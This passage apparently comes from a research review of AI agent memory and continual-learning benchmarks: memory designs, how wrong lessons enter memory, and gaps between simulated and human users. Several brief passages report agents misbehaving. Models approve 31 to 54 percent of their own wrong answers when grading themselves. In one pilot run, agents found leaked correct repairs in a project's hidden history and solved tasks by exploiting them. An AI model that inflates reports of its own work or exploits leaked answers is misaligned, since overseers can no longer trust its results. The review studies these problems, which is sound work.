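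A large gain doesn't necessarily mean a good overall score. Gemini 3.1 Pro with full history improved on its own reset run but still scored below GPT-5.4 without memory. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad gained 18.2%, not far behind full history, but overall it covered only 3.5% of the distance from GPT-5.4's reset score to the maximum, while full history covered 22.3%. A similar gain with a much lower overall score implies a lower starting score, so Sonnet probably did worse with the notepad even when nothing carried over between tasks.

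### Keeping old lessons and picking up new ones

Conditions change partway through the series, which lets Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first task after a change, when the system has only its experience from the old conditions. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks between changes, when it can also use feedback from the new conditions. In the database series, the first question after the migration tests stability, and the questions after that test plasticity. A system does well on the first question if it still uses whatever remains true and doesn't rely on the old table names.

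Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. Full history and Claude Code adapted best. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no stability, so they gained mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Asawa and colleagues also observed that models with full history relied too heavily on recent tasks and neglected older ones that were still relevant. Notes may avoid this because they summarize what many tasks have in common.

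These stability figures rest on few observations. The database series has only one migration, so five runs contain just five questions that test stability.

### Sequences built for reuse and ordinary ones

Unlike everyday work, Continual Learning Bench guarantees that earlier tasks are useful for later ones. *AgentCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, compares the two situations in coding, research and language tasks. Some of its sequences are built so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while its ordinary sequences don't guarantee this.

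Memory designs were hard to tell apart on the ordinary sequences but differed more clearly in plasticity on the sequences built for reuse. On ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often produced only small gains and sometimes lowered scores. Comparing memory designs therefore requires tasks where earlier work can be reused, but the gains on such tasks will probably be larger than in a job whose tasks have little in common. *ContinualSkillBench* has five domains of 100 connected subtasks each. Working through the subtasks in order generally helped, but the size of the gain varied widely by model and domain.

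In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) used standard tasks that were not designed for learning. They gave agents up to 20 errands on a simulated smartphone, from GAIA2, or up to 40 repairs to one software project, from SWE-Bench Pro. Agents did each task once in a fresh session and once in a continuing session, where the conversation and the agent's own files carried over from earlier tasks. The researchers repeated the whole procedure three to five times. Average success rates in the two set-ups differed by at most 1.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.3 points for GPT-5.4. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower in continuing sessions, although it was about as good as the other two at software repairs in fresh ones.

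None of the three models learned anything useful, judging by success rates alone. But all of them wrote 20% to 60% less in continuing sessions, and on the software tasks they inspected fewer files and made their first edit sooner. Continual Learning Bench would have counted some of this as learning, because its database and software series give higher scores to systems that take fewer steps. The shorter output doesn't necessarily make the work cheaper, since the model has to read a longer history each time.

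Carrying over the whole session also made the agents less consistent, although Microsoft expects memory to have the opposite effect. GPT-5.4's average on the software tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points. That share fell in eight of the nine combinations of model and task set.

A pilot run shows another risk of continuing sessions. A setup error had left the correct repairs in the software project's hidden history. Agents in continuing sessions found them on early tasks and were solving every task by the third, while agents in fresh sessions never did. Froger and colleagues excluded the run, but if they had missed the error, the result would have looked like a large gain from experience. Experimenters should therefore read the transcripts behind any sudden improvement.

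Froger and colleagues also found that models can be taught to handle a long history. Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model, solved 45.8% of the software tasks in fresh sessions and 25.6% in continuing ones. Further training on separate smartphone errands left the rate in continuing sessions at 24.4%. Training on the same errands in the middle of long sessions raised it to 42.0%, although the training included no software work. Most of this improvement came from practising with a long history already in the input, since models trained that way on one errand at a time reached 41.3%. Training in long sessions also helped on He and colleagues' tests of interdependent sessions, where the success rate on physics problems rose from 35% to 55%. This suggests that using past work well is partly a separate skill, which scores on isolated tasks don't measure.

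### Work assignments with a second try

*Continual Learning Exam* has 600 levels, arranged in 120 chains of five work assignments. A submission passes a level only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. A system that fails a level can't attempt the rest of that chain, which also counts as failed. One run allowed a single submission per level, and the other allowed one revision after feedback that identified only the checklist category at fault.

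Feedback and revision raised scores by a median of 5.3 points across 17 systems. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, went from 42.2% to 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 chains. Sonnet 5 gained the most, rising from 27.0% to 40.2%. The chains magnify such gains because a system that fixes a failed first assignment also gets to try the second. Sonnet's pass rate rose by 9 points on the first level and by 14 on the third.

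Neither run included a condition in which a system learned only that it had failed and could submit again, so the 5.3-point rise could come from the feedback or from the second try alone. An extra try alone added at least two points in *The Compliance Trap*, so it might explain a good part of the rise here too.

Each run also started from scratch, so the difference between them partly reflects chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro, running in the OpenClaw harness, scored 1.3 points lower with the second try than without it. A second submission can't turn a pass into a fail, so the drop must come from chance or from feedback that made the agent do worse on later tasks.

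Both runs kept memory throughout, so the test has no reset run either. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and recommends a comparison that resets memory before each chain. The published scores show no sign of improvement along the chains. The median pass rate was 62.5% for the first assignment and 8.3% for all five. A system with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each assignment would complete about the same share of chains, 9.5% (0.625⁵). The later assignments are supposed to be harder, though, which could hide some learning.

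### Quicker starts on research problems

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran the reset comparison on machine-learning research problems. An agent usually has 30 minutes to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution, which the researchers score on hidden data. The problems form nine series of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting the load on different parts of an electricity system. In the memory run, the agent keeps its conversation and all its files from one problem to the next.

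Besides the first and final solutions, Qin and colleagues score the search itself. If B is the time allowed and best(t) is the score of the best solution submitted by time t, the search score is

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ best(t) dt,

the average of the best score so far over the whole period. It counts as zero until the agent submits something that works. The table shows the memory run's lead over the reset run, on a scale of 0 to 100.

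| Agent's model | Search score | First solution | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.0 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents searched more efficiently with memory, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. On average, the best score so far was 24 points higher with memory than without it after a quarter of the time, and 1.2 points higher at the deadline.

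Kimi K3's large search gain came mainly from reaching a working solution sooner. With memory, it submitted its first one 9.2 minutes earlier, and at a typical score of about 70, that head start is worth about 21 points out of 100. Sonnet's first working solution came 8.6 minutes earlier and was also better. Sonnet still did clearly better with memory when Qin and colleagues measured time from the first working solution. When they also subtracted that solution's score, memory no longer gave any agent an advantage. Memory helped agents set up their work faster, perhaps because they could reuse code, but the tests showed no general sign that it made them better at improving a solution.

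Most of these comparisons use one pair of runs each. Qin and colleagues repeated the runs three times for GPT-5.6-Sol and found that its gain in search score varied by up to 7.1 points. They call this variation small, but it exceeds the agent's average gain of 6.1 points. The gains for Kimi and Sonnet are much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

A further experiment separated the effect of lessons from that of files. Every task in one energy-forecasting series began in a fresh session, and the agent got written cards with findings from earlier tasks in the series, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant ones improved the first solution of three agents by 2.6 to 5.9 points but lowered their search scores. Sonnet's first solution got 2.9 points worse, while its search score rose by 25.6. Relevant cards made the final solutions worse for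 one of the four agents and had little effect for the other three. With only one series tested, it is hard to conclude more than that relevant lessons didn't reliably lead to better outcomes than unrelated ones.

### Puzzles that come back

Continual-ARC, another test from November 2026, counts feedback against a budget. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes how the system works through a stream of small grid puzzles. Each puzzle returns later with a new input, so the system can reuse a stored method but not a stored answer. A wrong answer or a demonstration uses one unit of the budget for that puzzle, and leaving the puzzle unsolved uses all 16.

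Three agent harnesses running GPT-6 Luna with their usual memory saved at most 1.7 points of the budget, which is effectively nothing. One of them, Hermes, loaded its stored skills on nearly all of the 175 returns, but the skills held only general advice. Another never created its memory store in 600 sessions. When the experimenters told the same harnesses to store one working program per puzzle, they saved between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could save. The model could evidently store and reuse a method, but the harnesses didn't get it to do so without that instruction.

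Hermes loaded notes that named the puzzle on 46 of its return attempts. It solved the puzzle on 52% of those attempts, compared with 81% of the other 129. Hermes may have written more about the puzzles it found hard, so the comparison doesn't show that the notes lowered its success rate.

A system can also save the right information but fail to retrieve it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a harness that had a rule for every returning puzzle but selected six memory entries before it saw the task. Those six included the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle returned. Li and colleagues found that memory systems tested with simulated users also seldom retrieved the relevant preference.

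### Full history against designed memory

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history works better than using dedicated memory systems. The fairest way to check this is to compare memory designs that use the same model. The table shows full history's lead in normalized gain, in percentage points. The intervals are calculated from the published ones, assuming the runs are independent.

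| Model | Compared with | Lead of full history | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 7.2 | 2.2 to 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 1.5 | −5.2 to 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 12.3 | 2.7 to 21.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 11.5 | 2.1 to 20.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | −0.1 | −10.9 to 10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −3.2 | −8.0 to 1.6 |

Full history beat the notepad with two of the three models, but the notepad may have been better with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Full history also beat ACE and tied with Mem0 at the same cost. ACE and Mem0 ran only with GPT-5.4, so this test doesn't show how they would do with another model.

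The advantage looks even smaller on the online leaderboard that Asawa and colleagues maintain. In late November 2026 it listed a gain of 15.6% for the notepad with GPT-5.4, twice the figure in the paper, and 22.4% for Mem0 against 18.9% for full history. The costs match the paper's, so the researchers probably rescored the same runs. Claude Code and full history with Sonnet 4.6 tie for the highest gain, at 24.1%. ACE is still by far the most expensive system, with a gain of 7.7%. The leaderboard lists the same twelve systems as the paper and no models newer than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so it can't show whether the ranking holds for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

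Keeping the full history also works less well as the history grows. By default, Froger and colleagues let agents keep 200,000 tokens and summarised older material. When they raised the limit to a million on the software tasks, so that agents could keep nearly everything, all three models did worse in continuing sessions. GPT-5.4 dropped by 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 by 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro by 15.1. With a limit of only 32,000 tokens, success on the smartphone errands also fell, by 2 to 12 points even in fresh sessions, and two of the models wrote more in continuing sessions because they had to work out again what the summaries had dropped.

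Alternatively, the agent can search a full record kept outside the model's input. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the blog of the software company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) reports that this approach beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that stronger models made better use of it. Those benchmarks test recall, so the result doesn't show that agents with searchable records do better work. Kumar also found that "dreaming", in which a model reviews and reorganises its records between sessions, added nothing for strong models.

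Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) presents dreaming more favourably, as a way to organise memory and correct mistakes. According to PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, Opus 5 met 61% of the grading criteria on 25 questions about company documents when it had both a search tool and a linked wiki, and 53% with search alone. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance. On a task where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki brought no clear benefit. Lorica reports a bigger difference on questions about mergers that required facts from several documents, 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. These experiments compare ways of organising documents and don't measure what an agent learned from its own mistakes. Still, they suggest that the disagreement with Kumar may arise because organising the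 record in advance helps mainly when an answer has to combine many pieces of information.

The effect of instructions also depends on the model. In Anthropic's experiments, as Lorica describes them, stronger models often managed their memory better with broad goals than with detailed rules, while older models sometimes needed to be told to read their notes and test their assumptions. More explicit instructions raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. In another experiment, an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept ten and got much further.

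For a strong model and a few dozen related tasks, full history is therefore hard to beat, and a memory design that can't beat it isn't worth adding. Designed memory is easier to justify when the record no longer fits comfortably in the input, or when the model handles long inputs poorly, as Llama-3.3-70B did in MultiSessionCollab. DeepSeek v4 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same on two of the task sets in fresh sessions but diverged in continuing ones, so a model's ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to which kind of memory will suit it.

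## How wrong lessons enter memory

Memory can hurt a system even when it stores lessons accurately, because a lesson may have been wrong from the start. A lesson passes through five stages between one session and a later one. At the returns desk, the session is first judged a success or a failure (the outcome). The system then writes down why (the explanation), keeps or discards what it wrote (storage), finds it again for another customer (retrieval) and acts on it (use). If the assistant issues a label without a photo, the system may count the session as a success before the parcel comes back. The next kettle will then be refused even if every later stage works perfectly.

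Most experiments run the whole cycle and compare scores at the end, so they can't show at which stage a lesson went wrong. A few change only one stage.

### Failures recorded as successes

An agent at work rarely has an answer key, so many memory systems let the language model grade its own answers. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* measured how often models approve their own wrong answers. On factual questions, the rate was 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini.

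The study's main test was the database-query task described earlier, with 1,534 questions from a public benchmark called BIRD. For each question, the agent looked up four similar past cases and the grades it had given them, wrote a query, graded it and stored it. It approved 90% of its correct queries but also 76% of its wrong ones, so 42% of the queries it stored as correct were wrong.

Accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with this naive memory and 56.9% with the correction mentioned earlier. The correction lowered a query's stored grade if the query crashed, returned nothing or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. It missed many wrong queries, but 90% of those it flagged were wrong. It beat naive memory by 1.9 points in one task order (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6) and by 3.9 in another (2.1 to 5.6). The inflated grades therefore reduced the agent's accuracy somewhat, but not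 below that of the agent without memory.

The study also argues that such errors compound, because a wrong case in memory leads to new wrong answers, which the agent again approves. If an agent gets a share e of questions wrong, and approves a share ℓ of its wrong answers and s of its right ones, the share of approved records that are wrong is

eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

The study sets e to 0.32, the error rate when none of the retrieved cases was a wrong one marked as correct. This gives 0.28, and the study attributes the rest of the observed 0.42 to compounding. But the agent without memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong, and using that rate for e gives 0.43 without any compounding. The questions with no wrong cases marked as correct were probably easier. The experiment shows that inflated grades do harm, but it is weak evidence that the harm grows with time.

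Asking other models to regrade the records helped little. In a store of 300 factual answers, the correlation between an answer's grade and its accuracy was 0.22. Regrading with GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, but regrading with the small GPT-5.4-nano lowered it to 0.06. Checking the answers against retrieved documents raised it to 0.81. Language models tend to share misconceptions, so a check works better if it draws on evidence from outside the models.

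An attempt can be correctly marked as a success and still be a bad example to learn from. In *Hippo*'s tests on WebArena, a judge model flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted attempts as lucky. In 192 of these, the expected answer was that nothing could be found, and the agent had stopped without giving an answer. A system that stores such an attempt as good work may learn to give up early. Replacing the judge with plain success and failure labels lowered the success rate by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. The change also removed the judge's written diagnoses of failures, so lucky successes may explain only part of the loss.

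### Bad luck explained as a bad decision

Even when a session did fail, the system can attribute the failure to the wrong cause. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, isolated this error with 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting the night's sales records. Each task has two tools and a log of their past runs, in which the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. A script simulates the previous run by picking one of the tools, and the experiment assigns a success or a temporary error regardless of the choice.

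A language model then writes a lesson from that run, using ReasoningBank's published instructions with small changes. A fresh session of the same model gets the log, the result of the previous run, and one memory item, and names the tool it would use first. The memory item is the lesson from that run, a lesson from the same decision with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki specified the analysis in advance and collected about 90,000 answers from 11 models.

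After a chance failure of the better tool, models given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models given the irrelevant fact or the lesson from a success. The main estimate of the effect, which also subtracts any difference found after successes, is 11.2 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 12.6). Every model had the full log, so the lesson added no evidence. Because the worse tool succeeds 15 to 43 points less often, the effect would lower the success rate on the next run by roughly 2 to 5 points.

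Part of this effect may be reasonable caution. The effect was only 4.2 points in the half of the logs that included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. It was 18.1 points in the other half, where there might have been good reason to think the tool was still broken. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect. After them, models chose that tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. Under ReasoningBank's instructions for failed runs, the model has to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it, which presupposes a fault. That could explain why failures had more effect than lucky successes, but Nakayashiki didn't test it.

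Nakayashiki tried two remedies. One adds a note to the writer to judge the decision only by what was known before the outcome. The other uses a single instruction for both successes and failures, and lets the writer conclude that nothing needs to change. The table shows how often models chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one, for all 11 models together and for the six with a clear effect.

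| Model | Lesson | Lesson, added note | Lesson, single instruction | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

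Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the runs behind the main estimate. Both remedies worked on average, though neither clearly helped Mistral Large 4. The remedies might also suppress useful lessons, which the experiment could not test because none of its failures reflected a lasting change. For example, if a parcel is refused for lack of a photo, a writer too ready to blame chance would miss a lasting requirement.

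The experiment doesn't show exactly how the lesson causes harm. The same lesson had almost no effect when the previous run had succeeded (0.2%), and no version mentioned the failure without also giving advice. In the published examples, the lesson was to switch tools after an error during a run, but the model applied it to its first choice on the next run. So some of the harm may come from how models use lessons rather than how they write them.

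Comparing several attempts at the same task is another way to separate luck from skill. In *Hippo*'s WebArena tests, an agent that stored a separate lesson from each attempt succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% without memory. Lessons based on comparing eight attempts raised the success rate to 70.1%, though the two versions may also have stored different amounts of text. *CaliMem* (2026) instead has a data-analysis agent predict each result before seeing it, then revise its stored claims. On two biology tasks, this raised scores by 0.54 and 1.65 points over memory alone.

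### Lessons that hold only in some cases

A correct explanation can still produce a harmful lesson if the system saves it in too broad a form. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, measure this by running an agent with and without a lesson on different groups of tasks. For a lesson u and a group of tasks C, the effect is

Δ_C(u) = average over C of (score with u − score without u).

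The near-transfer gain is Δ on tasks that call for the lesson. Boundary harm is any drop on tasks that look similar but call for something else, and archive harm is any drop on tasks the agent had already solved. Suppose the returns-desk assistant saves the lesson "get a photo before issuing any label". If its success rate then rises from 40% to 90% on kettle returns and falls from 95% to 80% on jumper returns, the near-transfer gain is 50 points and the boundary harm is 15.

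In a preliminary study, Tang and colleagues found that many lessons both helped and did harm, and that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. Narrowing the conditions under which a lesson applies could reduce the harm while keeping much of the gain. They therefore built a gate that tests each lesson before saving it. By default, a lesson must raise the average score by at least 3 points on eight similar tasks, fail on no more than 5% of 16 counterexamples, and lower the average by no more than 1 point on 16 tasks the agent had already solved.

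The gate saved 104 of 380 lessons. Another 101 helped enough on similar tasks but failed the other checks, and these went wrong on an average of 22.8% of the counterexamples. Without the counterexamples, the share of harmful updates rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and success on τ-bench's retail tasks fell from 72.4% to 69.7%. Letting a language model decide which lessons to save, instead of running checks, lowered retail success to 68.1%.

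With only 16 counterexamples, the gate still lets some bad lessons through. A lesson that goes wrong in one in ten such cases would pass all 16 about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). The method also requires many runs, because testing one lesson on 40 tasks with and without it can take 80.

### What happens as the store grows

*Hippo* tested what happens when lessons accumulate without such checks. GPT-5.6 Sol worked through a long series of coding tasks, and at set points the researchers tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 new ones. With either Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank, it at first did better than it did without memory, but later did worse, on both sets. It fell behind sooner on the new tasks. After 400 tasks, the two memory stores held 270 and 665 entries, respectively.

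Hippo's own method held 83 entries at that point. It solved 86% of the first tasks and 82% of the new ones, at least 22 percentage points more than either of the other methods on each set. The experiment used only one task order, and order can change such results considerably. It also doesn't show why the older methods declined. They may have kept retrieving misleading lessons, or good lessons may have been crowded out.

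A further test on WebArena changed only how Hippo updates its store.

| Update method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% |
| Adds new lessons, changes nothing | 70.1% |
| Also rewrites and merges old lessons | 54.6% |
| Adds new lessons, deletes those they replace | 72.9% |

A memory that only added lessons still beat having no memory here. Repeatedly rewriting lessons did far more damage than letting them accumulate. On the long coding series, however, the version that only added lessons had a solve rate 14 to 16 points below the full method's, so deleting outdated lessons may matter more as the memory grows.

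Rewriting memory can erase the record of a mistake. Within single long web tasks, *AMBER* (2026) compared memory that overwrote its contents at every step with memory that only added entries. With overwriting, only 4.5% of runs still had the feedback on an error four steps later. After the website rejected an action, the agent repeated it 1.95 times on average with overwriting and 1.29 times without.

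Information can also disappear when the system first turns a conversation into notes. *MemoryTax* (2026) tested recall of a conversation from LoCoMo. With GPT-6 Luna, the memory product Mem0 scored 80%, compared with 92% when the model was given the full history. With Claude Opus 5.5, both scored 95%. Zep, another memory product, extracted 128 facts and scored 51% with GPT-6 Luna, and extracted 195 facts and scored 87% with Opus 5.5. The stronger model also answered the questions, so better notes may account for only part of the difference.

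### Old facts beside new ones

A lesson that was right when the system saved it can become wrong later. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TEPA* with 160 tasks in four phases of 40, repeated with 50 random seeds. The agent had to choose a tool, and in one phase the right choice reversed without notice. In that phase, append-only memory, which keeps every record active, had a success rate of 0.210, compared with 0.309 for no memory. TEPA takes a record out of use once enough later outcomes contradict it, and its success rate was 0.950.

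A fixed program made the choices in this test, so the figures show what happens when an agent follows its records mechanically, whereas a language model might notice the conflict. The harm was also confined to the reversal phase. Judging from the published averages, append-only memory did about 2 points better than TEPA over the other three phases. Saving only the most recent successful choice gave the same 0.210 as keeping everything, because the agent kept choosing the old tool and so had no new success to save.

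Outdated preferences lowered scores even more. After a simulated preference reversal, a system with append-only memory scored 0.138, while one with no memory scored 0.837. A version of TEPA that also tests new records scored 0.872, but over the whole series it did no better than having no memory. The current session already contained the new preference, so memory could add little.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on questions about facts that had been updated. It scored 58.3% with append-only memory and 89.0% with TEPA, but replacing each old value with the new one did just as well as TEPA. TEPA scored lower than append-only memory on questions that combine several facts (4% against 8%) and on very long records (0% against 35%).

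In the agent logs from *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), when a search returned both an old and a new value, the agents averaged them, asked the user or picked the old one. The records had no dates or sources to help them choose, so the study recommends overwriting facts that change, such as addresses. This is compatible with *AMBER*'s result, because an address has one current value, while a record of a failed action stays useful after the next step.

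Similarity searches also return lessons that don't apply. In *Hippo*'s records, 363 WebArena requests had a stored lesson from the same type of task, and similarity search ranked such a lesson first for 217 of them. When a language model chose from the top five results, it picked one from the same type of task for 273. Another 389 requests had no matching lesson, but similarity search still returned something every time. The language model rejected all the results for 62% of these requests.

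### Following a note or ignoring it

Models can fail a task because they follow an incorrect note in memory. In a test of *Magnolia* (2026), a memory system for computational chemistry, agents copied an outdated setting from a memory entry and failed. After someone corrected the entry, agents running the same model passed. The test involved few runs, but it isolates the entry as the cause of the failure.

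Systems may also ignore their notes. *Hippo* reports that Zhao and colleagues replaced stored lessons with meaningless symbols and found that success didn't consistently fall. They attributed this to the lessons being too general to be useful. A system with such notes can appear to be learning even though its memory has no effect.

The timing of advice matters too. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tests a second model that monitors the agent during τ²-bench's customer-service tasks and controls when it gets reminders. The reminders improved results in all three domains when used with a store of facts from the task so far. Without the store, they improved results in telecom but worsened them in airline.

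### When the simulated user is the source of the error

These experiments provide little direct evidence about faulty simulated users. The τ-bench and τ²-bench tests involve simulated customers, but programs check the results. Nobody in these studies deliberately made a simulated user err and tracked whether the error entered memory, so the effects of such errors have to be inferred.

A user who praises weak answers would probably do the same damage as a lenient self-grader. Suppose the returns-desk assistant mishandles 40% of sessions. Customers praise 90% of the good sessions, but also 60% of the bad ones because the label came quickly. By the formula above, 31% of the sessions the assistant stores as successes would be wrong. If customers praised only 10% of the bad sessions, the figure would be 7%. MemoryBench's simulated users were easy to please, but none of its experiments varied their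 leniency to measure the effect on memory.

A simulated user who misstates its goal can cause failures similar to Nakayashiki's chance failures. If a simulated customer is instructed to seek an exchange but asks for a refund, an assistant that grants the refund will fail the final check and may save the lesson that it should offer exchanges first. *UserProxyBench* shows that agents fail far more often when the simulated user strays from its goal, and Nakayashiki shows that failures unrelated to a decision can produce bad lessons. It is plausible but untested that simulated users who stray from their goals cause agents to save bad lessons.

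Contradictions are harder to handle than changed facts. If a customer first asks for phone calls and later objects to them, the customer may have changed their mind, or the model playing the customer may have made a mistake. The old preference should be overwritten only in the first case. TEPA waits for several contrary outcomes, which should protect it from a single mistake but delays its response to a real change.

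An experimenter could test all three faults by introducing them into a known share of practice sessions while a program records what really happened. Comparing the saved lessons with that record would show which errors reached memory, and testing the system on held-out tasks with a reliable user would show how much those errors reduce its performance. The experimenter could also check whether counterexamples or more careful instructions for writing lessons still help when the false information comes from the user.

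## Whether gains with simulated users carry over to people

Accurate lessons in a system's memory are of little use to people if they only suit simulated users. But a simulated user can be unrealistic without doing harm. An assistant may still learn the photo rule from a simulated customer who says "please" too often. So whether simulated users behave like people is a separate question from whether a system that improved with them also improves for people. Researchers have studied the first question far more than the second.

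### The same 165 tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, from Carnegie Mellon University, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people in the United States. Three people played the customer in each of the 165 retail and airline tasks, working from the written instruction. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. The table compares people's messages with GPT-4o's, using counts from simple word and pattern matching.

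| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give more information early than people did. In a subset of 50 tasks, people wrote 32% of their words in their first two messages, while GPT-5-mini wrote 43%. In a task about returning an air purifier, GPT-4o finished in three turns as the customer, while a person who answered in fragments and wasn't sure which order it was took eight.

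The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models simulated the user, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. With four models specially trained to imitate people, it did worse than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following role instructions rather than to greater realism.

They also combined behaviour, ratings and success rates into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike.

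The real gap may be larger. The participants were acting, and the researchers used a language model to discard conversations in which people hadn't played their role well enough. In a trial, this filter rejected six of 40 conversations that a researcher had accepted, so it may have removed some of the more erratic customers.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 63.6% with human customers and 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models played the customer. The agent was GPT-5.5, but its reported success rate with people is identical to the one for GPT-5.2. If the GPT-5.2 result with people was reused, part of the gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

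### Generous ratings

After each conversation, the 451 people rated the agent, and the researchers had language models rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1, which they examined most closely, rated the agent higher than people did on how human it seemed (by 55% of the scale) and on overall performance (by 18%), but slightly lower on whether it had completed the task.

Participants also considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's database check. The check may still be right, because customers can't see the database and may not notice a mistake. But a system that learns from customers' satisfaction could learn different things from the same conversations than one that learns from the check.

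In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave each person's profile to a language model that repeated the tasks. The simulated shoppers rated their own satisfaction more conservatively than the people did. They closely matched people's decisions on whether to buy anything, but only about 2% of them chose the same product as the person they simulated.

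### Difficulty, dialect and country

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked how well simulated users predict an agent's success with different groups of people. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person attempted four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

The researchers ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then chose three tasks at each of the six possible success counts, from zero to five. The simulated success rate over the 18 tasks is therefore 50%, and with American participants it was 45.2%.

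Although the averages differed little, the gaps at particular levels of simulated success were larger. On tasks the agent always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of them. The average absolute gap across the six levels was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of that error would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty. A task with a 30% chance of success will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, and would then count as always failing. Chance is less likely to explain the shortfall at the 60% level. The agent averaged 67.8% over all the retail tasks, so rerunning those three tasks with the same simulator would probably give a little more than 60%. With three tasks per level, one unusual task could still make a large difference.

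The differences between groups of Americans were also large. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate is based on only 22 people. Success rates with real and simulated users differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

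Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates did not differ statistically significantly between India (46.2%), Kenya (43.5%) and Nigeria (43.7%). Over all 115 retail tasks, changing the model that played the customer from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

### What these differences do to a learning experiment

Simulated users may be easier or harder to work with than people. Comparing runs that keep memory with runs that reset it corrects for this if it shifts scores by the same amount in both, but not if simulated users give the system more or less to learn than people do.

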